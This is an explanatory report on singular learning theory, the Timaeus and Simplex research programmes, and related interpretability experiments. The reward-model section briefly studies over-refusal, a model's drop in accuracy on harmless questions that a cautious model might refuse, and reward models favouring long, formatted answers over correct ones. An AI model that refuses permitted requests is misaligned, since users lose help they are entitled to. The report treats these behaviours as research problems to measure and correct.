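The summit left some participants with the impression that SLT had explained why neural networks generalise. Joar Skalse, who had attended the summit and had earlier researched the same puzzle, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that it had not. The puzzle is that a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, whereas a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should, by default, do badly. Redundancy among the network's parameters does not rule out bad solutions, because researchers can train the same network to give random answers on those new images. Something in the network or its training must therefore favour functions that generalise.

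Skalse disputed that a low λ means a simple function, a step in the argument that Bayesian learners generalise because they favour low λ. His counterexample was a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to 4, with products of parameters as coefficients. Given the single data point (1, 1), a sensible guess is the constant function 1. Skalse argued that the machine would favour x⁴ instead, because more of its parameters are free to vary when it represents x⁴.

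Murfet did not check the details but agreed that such models exist. A simple example has one parameter, w, and predicts (1 + w³)z² from an input z. When w is 0, the model predicts z², and the squared error grows like w⁶ near there, so λ is 1/6. When w is −1, it predicts 0, and the error grows like (w + 1)² near there, so λ is 1/2. By this measure, z² is simpler than the constant 0 only because of how w enters the formula.

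Murfet's reply separated two puzzles. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. Murfet thought SLT came close to solving it, since the expected error depends on λ and not on the number of parameters. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people actually use. Any solution to that has to involve facts about neural networks, and SLT had very few of them. Murfet wrote the expected error of a setting drawn from the posterior as

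L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is another of Watanabe's geometric quantities, the singular fluctuation. The second puzzle then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of all three. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction of the problem, but still did not consider it an explanation.

Murfet also accepted that the introductory posts had not done enough to prevent the misunderstanding. Carroll, who had written some of them, suggested that Skalse's criticism was really aimed at SLT's proponents, because Watanabe's theorems are precise and Skalse disputed none of them.

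Hoogland defended the link between λ and simplicity for networks. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them vanishes, and the hidden joint can move without changing the graph. A simpler function has fewer visible kinks, so it leaves more parameters free. In Skalse's machine, by contrast, the same kinds of freedom exist everywhere. Skalse replied that Hoogland was probably right about networks, but that this was an extra assumption about how networks turn parameters into functions, not a consequence of SLT.

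Skalse preferred to study directly how parameters map to functions. On this account, random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and gradient descent behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the data. Another commenter objected that almost any simply described method of turning parameters into functions gives very complicated functions a low probability, including polynomial fitting, which generalises badly. So this account does not explain why networks do better than polynomials.

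Skalse and Murfet disagreed less about what SLT was useful for. Skalse thought it might well explain sudden changes in training, such as grokking, and Murfet thought this was a more promising use of the theory than explaining generalisation.

Skalse's other complaint was that Watanabe's results describe the limit of unlimited data, where older theory already guarantees good generalisation. Murfet thought experiments would have to show whether the formula was useful at realistic sample sizes, and had been pleasantly surprised by how well it worked in a toy model with fairly little data. Dmitry Vaintrob later made the complaint more specific in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Networks have so many parameters that, with finite data, the error in the approximation could be exponentially large in the number of parameters, and success in a toy model does little to rule this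 out.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The most common objection to SLT was that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning. Skalse did not press it, because experiments had suggested that gradient descent gives similar results. Some people closer to SLT took the objection more seriously. Hoogland had called it the "biggest source of doubt" in January, and Murfet thought the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning was wider than Skalse did. Vaintrob gave the example of networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorise their training examples even though a general solution exists. Vaintrob thought nobody could explain this without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian sampling.

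The gap between SLT's results and actual training was still open two years later. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) noted that most of those results concern Bayesian learning and that training does not necessarily find the most probable parameters, although the theory had been a useful guide to experiments.

The best theoretical evidence of a connection came in August 2026. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied a point that moves downhill on the loss while receiving small random pushes. This simplifies how networks train, where the noise comes from using only a few examples at each step.

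For the loss x²y², the valley around the horizontal arm of the cross widens towards the centre and is ten times as wide at x = 0.1 as at x = 1. Random pushes therefore tend to move a point on this arm inwards, with an average pull of 1/x. Larsson's calculation suggests that the point reaches the crossing, where the multiplicity is higher, and stays there. For the loss x⁴y², λ is 1/2 on the horizontal axis and 1/4 on the vertical axis. A point that starts on the horizontal axis drifts to the vertical one and then wanders along it indefinitely.

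Larsson derived a similar motion for any analytic loss, in which the point can pass from higher λ to lower λ but not back. If real training behaves like this, it tends towards the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, without doing any Bayesian calculation. But Larsson did not prove that the noisy process converges to this motion. The pushes are equally strong in every direction, unlike in ordinary training, and the theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their losses are not analytic. It also deals with the loss on a fixed set of examples, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the average over all possible data. The result also does not answer Skalse's objection, because a process that tends towards low λ will only find functions that generalise if low λ corresponds to simplicity.

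Researchers who run experiments have mostly worked around the problem. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the setting w* that training has reached and constructs a Bayesian model around it, with a prior proportional to

exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2)

A larger γ keeps the model closer to the trained parameters, w*. Quantities from SLT then describe the region around w*, however training reached it. The method therefore doesn't assume that training is Bayesian, but for the same reason it cannot explain why training arrived at those parameters instead of others. In *Math for AI safety*, a September 2026 survey meant to recruit mathematicians, Levine (2026) was still asking specialists in analysis and geometry which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data.

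## Timaeus: experiments and hiring, 2023 to 2026

When Timaeus started in October 2023, its founders did not know whether anyone could measure the quantities of singular learning theory (SLT) in a realistic network. A group based mainly in Melbourne had just used sampling to estimate one of them, the learning coefficient λ, and most of Timaeus's later experiments rely on the same kind of sampling.

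### Estimating λ by moving the parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a network with trained parameters w*, move the parameters about at random nearby, and record how much the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples and β is 1/ln n.

This follows from the simplest case of Watanabe's volume formula, V(ε) ≈ cε<sup>λ</sup>. The formula implies that the settings with an excess loss of about ε have a volume proportional to ε<sup>λ−1</sup>. The sampler visits each of them with a probability proportional to e<sup>−nβε</sup>. Together, these give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ leaves λ. An ordinary curved direction should therefore add 1/2 to the estimate.

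The sampler is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step it changes the parameters by

(η/2) × (−nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w* − w)) + random noise of variance η

The first term moves the parameters towards lower loss. The second pulls them back towards w* with strength γ, so that they do not drift to a different solution. The noise keeps them moving. Researchers discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

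The tether also affects the answer. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the contribution is not quite 1/2 but

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700. A weakly curved direction with h = 0.001 then adds 0.45 to the estimate if γ is 1, but only 0.04 if γ is 100. Across many such directions, the total can depend heavily on γ. The step size η matters too, since large steps distort the sampling and small ones explore very little. The estimates in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed tuning to be numerically stable. One experiment used γ = 5 and another used γ = 1 with steps a sixth of the size.

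No theorem guarantees that samplers of this kind converge for neural networks, so *From Global to Local* (2025) recommends testing them on models whose λ is known. The best candidates are deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The smallest interesting one has two parameters, x and y, and if the correct answer is always 0, its loss is x²y², whose minima form a cross. Theorists know the exact λ of much larger ones, and the estimates by Lau and colleagues matched these values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

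Ordinary networks have no known λ to check an estimate against, so a single estimate for one network means much less than a comparison between networks. Lau and colleagues therefore compared estimates between versions of the same image classifier, changing one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images, even where the training loss had reached zero and so was the same for every version.

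### When structure forms, and where

In early 2024 Timaeus reported distinct stages in the training of two small transformers, a language model with 3 million parameters and a 50,000-parameter model that learned linear regression. Researchers found the stages by looking for the changes in structure and geometry that singular learning theory predicts. Some were "hidden" transitions that nobody had noticed before. Timaeus considered these results promising enough to continue.

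A stage shows when something forms in the model, but not where. A follow-up study that year estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head by sampling only that head's parameters and freezing the rest. These refined coefficients distinguished heads with different jobs in the 3-million-parameter model, which has two layers of eight heads. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that five heads made up the induction circuit, which repeats phrases from earlier in a text. The other six heads in the second layer mostly predicted common phrases, a role identified by deleting a head (ablation) and seeing which predictions got worse.

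### Susceptibilities

The refined coefficients still did not connect a head with particular patterns in the data. Baker and colleagues did this by borrowing the idea of a susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In a network, the outside influence is a small change in the training data. The susceptibility of a head to a particular token in its context is

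χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here L is the overall loss, ℓ is the loss on the token, and φ is the rise in L when only that head's parameters move. Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

A covariance can predict how a small change in the data would affect the average of φ. Suppose the data contained slightly more of one token. A Bayesian learner would then give less probability to the settings that predict this token badly. If φ is high in those settings, its average must fall. Researchers can therefore measure the response from the existing samples, without retraining the network.

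For example, suppose three sampled settings of a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on "Nanda" after a repeated "Neel" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The susceptibility is −0.0006. Damaging the head makes this prediction worse, so the head probably helps to make it. Baker and colleagues say the head "expresses" the pattern. They subtract each head's average and read a positive result as a sign that the head suppresses the pattern.

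They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model, then looked for the main directions of variation in each layer. The first direction accounted for 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other, and was related to where words begin and end. The second accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four models they trained. A third was loosely related to matching brackets.

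The method passed this test, but researchers already knew about the induction circuit. Without that knowledge, they might not have picked out a direction that accounted for under 2% of the variation. Baker and colleagues also called the effect of the sampler's settings "poorly understood".

### Spectroscopy

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Pythia-14M, a language model whose structure they did not know in advance. It has 14 million parameters and belongs to a family that researchers often use because its training data and checkpoints are public. Chemists infer a molecule's structure by shining light on it and measuring which frequencies it absorbs. Gordon and colleagues instead varied the data and recorded how every attention head responded to each of 780,000 tokens in context.

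Each token becomes a point with one coordinate per head. The researchers linked every point to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to the outside, as measured by conductance. This is roughly the number of links leaving a group divided by all the links its members have, so a random group scores about 1 and a tight cluster scores much less. They found 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and the bracket in f(x) is separate from the one in a list item such as (a). Different letters share a cluster when they are all variables after a multiplication sign. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

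Their explanation for the clusters uses linear algebra. The probabilities of every possible next token after every possible context form an enormous table, which a singular value decomposition splits into patterns called modes. In a toy case, a full stop can lead to either a capitalised word or a new line. One mode is the average of these continuations and the other is the contrast between them. The susceptibility of a token is then a sum over pairs of modes:

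χ = Σ (how far the pair explains the token) × (how strongly the network responds to the pair) − a constant

Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. The formula for the sum is a theorem, but nobody can compute the modes of real text, so the link between a particular cluster and mode remains a hypothesis.

About half the clusters (259 of 510) matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. This agreement between a method based on parameters and one based on activations is encouraging, but the exact share means little because the clusters and features came from different models, and a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster.

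The results for larger models are mixed. Clusters found in the smallest model still held together when the researchers used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the method seems to lose resolution as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier with so many dimensions, and they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the method at frontier scale.

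More theoretical work also uses the same mathematics. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) adapts susceptibilities to noisy versions of Turing machines, the idealised computers that logicians study, to examine how much of a machine's inner structure can be recovered from the loss around it.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A closely related tool estimates how much one training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. The classical formula, called an influence function, multiplies by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. If the loss is flat in some direction, the curvature there is zero and the inverse does not exist. Neural networks have many flat directions, which SLT was built to handle.

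*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which Hoogland co-wrote, replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance between the two losses over sampled settings. The estimator scales to models with billions of parameters. It matched the best classical approximations and needed less computation for questions about a few specific examples, because the classical methods require a lot of computation up front. This may be the clearest case of SLT researchers producing a tool that people with no interest in SLT could use.

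### Using the same equations to steer training

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in data, then solving the equation the other way round should give the change that produces a desired response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the data, dμ lists the responses and χ is the table of susceptibilities. They choose dμ and calculate dh = χ<sup>†</sup>dμ. The symbol χ<sup>†</sup> stands for the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change that would work.

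They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. When they gave the relevant tokens no weight in training, the circuit barely formed. When they gave them four times the normal weight, it formed sooner, and often with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

A second experiment tried to choose which of two algorithms a model would learn. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Its answers on the missing strings show which rule it learned. With the original data, 100 retrained models rejected those strings 31% of the time on average, so most of them were counting.

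Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet found that adding strings that were almost nested would raise λ for the nesting rule. When they added them, λ rose as predicted, and all 100 new models learned to count. They then added strings with almost equal numbers of brackets, hoping to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both rules. It fell further for nesting, so the change still favoured nesting, and the average rose to 50%.

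In both cases training moved towards the rule whose relative λ had fallen, which is some of the better evidence that the Bayesian theory has some bearing on ordinary training. The susceptibilities were less reliable. In the second case they led the researchers to expect the wrong change in λ. Removing the correct rule also proved far easier than instilling it.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

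By September 2026 Wang and Murfet were working at Resolution, a newer alignment organisation. That month, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) scaled patterning up to a reward model of practical size. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Reward models tend to score long, heavily formatted answers higher, even when those answers are wrong.

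The team used a benchmark with a "hard" part, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and an "easy" part, where the right answer does. They wanted to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part. They used the pseudo-inverse to convert these goals into a weight for each of 74,508 pairs of answers in the training data. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

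After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Style affected the model's judgments less, but the model was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The method also lowered accuracy from 96% to 52% on the easy part of the harmless questions that a cautious model might refuse. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The calculation had sharply cut the weight of these pairs, and restoring it recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. This is a good argument for the method, because an engineer can inspect the weights to see which examples caused a problem. A more detailed target with 15 measurements avoided the drop, but gained only 10 points on the hard part and lost about 4 on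 a second benchmark.

The weights also raised accuracy on the hard part in other models, without any new sampling. The gain was 16 points in a 2-billion-parameter model of the same family and 14 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 3 points in a model from a different family.

However, estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. SteerRM, a competing method that switches off formatting features found by sparse autoencoders, needs no retraining and has a reported gain of up to 13 points on a different model. Wang and colleagues also made changes far larger than the linear theory's guarantees cover, and used the same benchmark to set the target and measure success. The result shows that patterning can work on a real problem, but not yet that it is a better choice than the alternatives.

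### An outside test

Almost all of this evidence came from Timaeus and its collaborators. In November 2026 three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an independent check, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They pointed out that researchers had applied SLT's estimates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but never where someone had identified the mechanism by other means. They used ablations and similar interventions to find a bracket-closing circuit in Pythia-1B, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, and compared it with the geometry at 154 points during training.

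Their first finding was that, under standard settings, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the sampler was tethered to the trained parameters tightly enough to prevent this, the measurement reflected only the tether. If this is true of other large models, many published estimates describe a region where the network no longer behaves like the trained model.

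Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to settings that preserve the predictions. In those settings, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For the smallest moves, a calculation from curvature alone came within 0.04% of the average loss, so the higher-order behaviour that SLT is designed to capture was barely detectable.

They also asked whether the geometry shows which components matter. When a component's curvature changed during training, its importance under ablation tended to change too, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own history with the average history of all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. At the end of training, rankings of components by estimated λ and by ablation had a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial bracket task. The correlation was only 0.16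 on natural text with brackets, although the team had not identified the circuit there.

The study covered one model and mostly one artificial task, and other quantities in it did track individual components. Still, the result is a serious problem for the claim that λ can locate mechanisms in large models. The steering results depend less on that claim, because a reweighting can succeed even if the samples behind it describe the trained network poorly. None of these experiments tried to catch a dangerous capability as it forms, which was the original promise of developmental interpretability.

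### From three founders to about 20 staff

Timaeus began with three core members and a $142,000 grant. Hoogland was executive director. Van Wingerden, who like Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam, had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm and ran operations and finance. Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. Murfet, the leading mathematician behind Timaeus, set the research agenda but kept his university post and was not on the Timaeus payroll.

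By early 2024 there were six people, including two research assistants. Timaeus said that it was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety, had money until October, and was short of senior researchers who could lead projects. In July 2024 it advertised for two more research assistants. Its later notices were more ambitious:

| Deadline | Posts | Pay | Qualification for research scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
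| February 2025 | 1 research lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Bachelor's degree |
| September 2025 | 1 engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | None advertised |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers, number not given | $50–100 an hour | Graduate degree or equivalent |
| April 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer, possibly a research lead | $80,000–200,000 a year | Graduate degree or equivalent |

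The top of the April range included a 25% bonus for working in Berkeley, Melbourne or London. Pay had risen a great deal since 2024, but in January 2026 Timaeus offered only hourly contracts, tied to grants of six months to a year, and could not promise work beyond that. By April it also offered ordinary employment and had a team of about 20.

None of these notices required deep knowledge of SLT. In April 2026 Timaeus still asked only for some familiarity with its research. Few people had studied the theory, so this was realistic, and it meant that mathematicians from other fields could apply without retraining first.

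Timaeus's February 2025 job notice listed running experiments first among a research scientist's duties, on models with hundreds to billions of parameters. Theory was one of Timaeus's research areas, but the listed duties did not include proving theorems. In September 2025, the only open post was for an engineer to help scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. The January 2026 notice was much like the one from February 2025.

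The April 2026 notice was the first of the four to describe a job for a theorist. Timaeus wanted someone comfortable proving theorems, preferably with a doctorate in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Programming was only a plus, especially experience with proof languages such as Lean, which MIRI had also favoured in 2016. The other two profiles were an experimentalist to scale up the methods and a statistician to improve the sampler, which Timaeus called "the computational backbone of everything we do".

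Timaeus has not published how its staff divide their time, so its job notices are the best guide. The 2025 and April 2026 notices advertised nine posts, not counting a possible research lead in April. Three were for engineers, and if the three scientists hired in April matched the three profiles, only one was mainly for proving theorems. Most of the new work was therefore experiments, software and sampling, which required people to understand the mathematics but not to add to it. Timaeus's existing theorists had backgrounds in fields such as algebraic geometry, information theory and statistical physics.

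On the skills test, Timaeus was a better employer for a mathematician than most interpretability teams, though it had few posts for pure theorists. It did less well on the questions test. In 2024 it hoped that a new line of research on the geometry of programs would help explain goal-directedness and power-seeking. In 2026 its basic research included connections with Solomonoff induction, which weights programs by their length, as AIXI does. But its two main programmes, spectroscopy and patterning, studied the structure of trained networks.

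The balance between mathematics and engineering was also becoming less clear. By April 2026 AI assistants at Timaeus were doing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code, and the main bottleneck was checking and directing their work. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students and favoured applicants with that experience. It was also starting a fellowship for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who wanted to keep their academic posts. The hiring preference and the fellowship both suited an established professor better than a new mathematics PhD looking for a first job.

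## Simplex and computational mechanics as a route for physicists, 2024 to 2026

Simplex, which Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded in 2024, starts from the data and works out what any good predictor would have to keep track of, whereas Timaeus's researchers study a network through its parameters. Simplex's theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the minimal hidden structure needed to predict a random process. The field grew out of chaos theory, which had shown that physicists can predict some systems only for a limited time even when they know the exact laws. Its basic rule, which Riechers explained in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024), an episode of AXRP, is that a predictor can treat two histories as one if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

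### One belief update by hand

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. The standard example in this research is the Mess3 process, which has three states (1, 2 and 3) and three symbols (A, B and C). In the version that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the symbol that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

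Multiplying these numbers gives one matrix per symbol. Each entry is the probability of printing that symbol and ending in a particular state, given the old state. These are the matrices for A and B:

| Old state | A, new state 1 | A, new state 2 | A, new state 3 | B, new state 1 | B, new state 2 | B, new state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
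| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Write it as a row of numbers η, and write T<sub>x</sub> for the matrix of the symbol x. When x appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT<sub>x</sub> / (sum of the entries of ηT<sub>x</sub>)

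Before any symbol appears, η is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is A, the entry for state 1 becomes (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3, or 0.283, and the other two entries become 0.025 each. Dividing each entry by their total, 0.333, gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Now suppose that B follows. The three entries are

- state 1: 0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 = 0.0579
- state 2: 0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 = 0.0967
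- state 3: 0.85 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.0675 = 0.0085

The three numbers add up to 0.163, which is the probability the observer had given to B. Dividing each by 0.163 gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours state 2, but the earlier A keeps state 1 plausible. If the symbols had come in the opposite order, the first two numbers would be swapped.

The three numbers add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Seeing an A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one near the first corner. Even an observer who had been certain of state 2 would give state 1 a probability of 0.37 after an A. B and C shrink the triangle towards the other two corners in the same way. The three smaller triangles overlap a little and leave a hole in the middle. Each further symbol shrinks the whole figure, including its hole,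 towards one of the corners. The result is a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. An observer of a three-state machine may therefore have to distinguish infinitely many beliefs, so predicting the process is much harder than generating it.

### The fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 activations per position, to predict the next Mess3 symbol from up to ten earlier ones. The training data contained only symbols, never hidden states or beliefs. For every possible input, the researchers calculated the correct belief b and recorded the activations a in the last layer. They then used ordinary linear regression to fit

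b ≈ Wa + c

with the same matrix W and offset c for all inputs. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points, but it cannot carry out the Bayesian updating itself. The fitted points reproduced the fractal closely.

A regression on 64 activations might find a desired shape in almost anything. To rule this out, the researchers assigned the same set of beliefs to the wrong inputs, and the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The researchers also fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and still found the fractal in the other 80%, so the regression had not just memorised its examples. The fractal sharpened gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture or the random starting parameters.

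In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief exactly, so the network might store only its next-symbol predictions. The second experiment therefore used a process that prints two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. An observer who knows that the first random bit comes next and one who knows that the second comes next both expect 0 or 1 equally, but only the second observer will be able to predict the symbol after that with certainty. This process has 36 belief states. The distances between them accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for the distances between next-symbol predictions. The researchers found this structure only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

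These experiments showed that a linear map can read beliefs from a network, but did not test whether the network uses those beliefs to make its predictions. Linear storage is an experimental finding about trained networks, and the theory does not require it. A participant in a hackathon on this research built a transformer by hand that handles the second process without storing beliefs linearly.

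### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule processes symbols one at a time, whereas an attention layer reads all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences of this difference in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. The information a head copies from a position can depend only on that position, so the best the head can do is calculate how each symbol alone would change the starting belief and add up the changes.

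In the example of A followed by B, A alone would by now leave a belief of (0.77, 0.11, 0.11), and B alone would give (0.075, 0.85, 0.075). Adding both changes to the starting belief gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which includes a negative probability. The correct belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), so the MLP layer that follows has to correct the result.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in trained transformers. Between attention and the MLP, the activations formed the fractal that the adding-up formula predicts, and after the MLP they formed the true one. The theory also predicted how quickly attention should fade with distance. If the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x, a symbol's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x at each step. The factor is 0.85 in the worked example and was 0.55 in one of the trained models, whose attention followed the prediction closely.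 This is a more demanding test than finding the fractal at the end, because the theory has to explain what a particular part of the network does.

### Mixed sources and quantum generators

In July 2025, Simplex published a progress report that applied the theory to in-context learning, a language model's ability to improve at a task as it processes a prompt, without any change to its parameters. Training text comes from many sources, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code, so a predictor must infer both which source produced the text and what state that source is in.

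Simplex illustrated this with 29 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose the prompt comes from the fair coin. Before the first toss, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads, and the expected loss is 1 bit. After one head, the coins biased towards heads become more likely, and the best prediction for another head rises to about 66%. This temporarily raises the expected loss on the fair coin's next toss to 1.07 bits. Networks trained on such coins showed the same early rise in loss. A model's behaviour on a prompt therefore depends on the other sources in its training data, even unrelated ones.

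Another project tested whether beliefs always form a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, called a simplex. They do for a hidden Markov model with finitely many states, because the model is always in exactly one of them. But some sequences have no such model. The Bloch Walk process would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states, but a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it. The Moon process would need infinitely many qubits, but only a few numbers in a "post-quantum" formalism that corresponds to no known physics. Networks trained on these sequences learned the compact geometry in each case, so a researcher who looks only for simplexes could miss much of what a network represents. The networks ran on ordinary computers, so the result concerns the arithmetic they use to summarise the past.

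All these processes are tiny compared with language. As Shai and colleagues had acknowledged, a full belief state for natural text would need more dimensions than a model's activations have, so the model would have to compress it. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues described one way a model could do this. They combined five independent processes, each with beliefs that vary in two dimensions, and gave every combination of outputs its own symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that there were five parts.

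A belief about all five parts together varies in 3<sup>5</sup> − 1, or 242, dimensions, but if the parts are independent, ten numbers are enough, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. During training, the network's activations shrank to about ten dimensions. Networks large enough to represent all 242 gave similar results. When the researchers linked the parts so that treating them separately reduced accuracy somewhat, the networks still learned to treat them separately first and added dimensions later. If this tendency holds for language, a researcher could study a large model's beliefs one small part at a time.

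### The search in Gemma-2-9B

In April 2026 Levinson, an independent researcher with a scholarship and computing resources from Simplex, reported a search for belief geometry in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google language model with 9 billion parameters (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so Levinson could not calculate the correct beliefs and fit a map to them. Levinson instead took the 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer, grouped those with related directions, and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. The search produced 13 candidate groups.

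Such a shape can appear even when the model represents no belief. If three features respond separately to first-person, second-person and third-person text, their activity could fill a triangle with one feature at each corner, even if the model never combines them into a probability. Levinson called this a tiling artifact. If a position in the triangle does represent a belief, all its coordinates together should predict the next word better than any single feature does.

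Five of the 13 candidates passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior of the shape, and two passed in both places. For comparison, Levinson grouped the features at random and found three groups that met the same geometric criteria, none of which passed. This is weak evidence, because if the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, all five would have landed on real candidates about 29% of the time. Far fewer random groups than real ones met the geometric criteria, but that doesn't rule out look-alikes, which also have the right geometry.

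Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The best candidate, which seemed to track grammatical person, scored 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unmodified text. A single feature predicted better than the coordinates did in the interior of that triangle, where a mixture should matter most. The candidate with the clearest advantage in prediction had no clear meaning. Levinson called the results preliminary evidence and said the main obstacle was the lack of natural text with known hidden states.

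*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (August 2026) added a known hidden variable to realistic language. Transformers learned the variable, but the ring shape the researchers had planted was not dominant in the activations, and they did not test whether it affected the models' predictions.

The evidence from large models is much stronger when the text is artificial. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) took six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters and, without further training, gave them long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. After 15,000 letters, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the predictions shifted to match the new beliefs. When they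 did this in the later layers, the predictions were about as accurate for the new beliefs as the unmodified model's had been for the old ones. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect.

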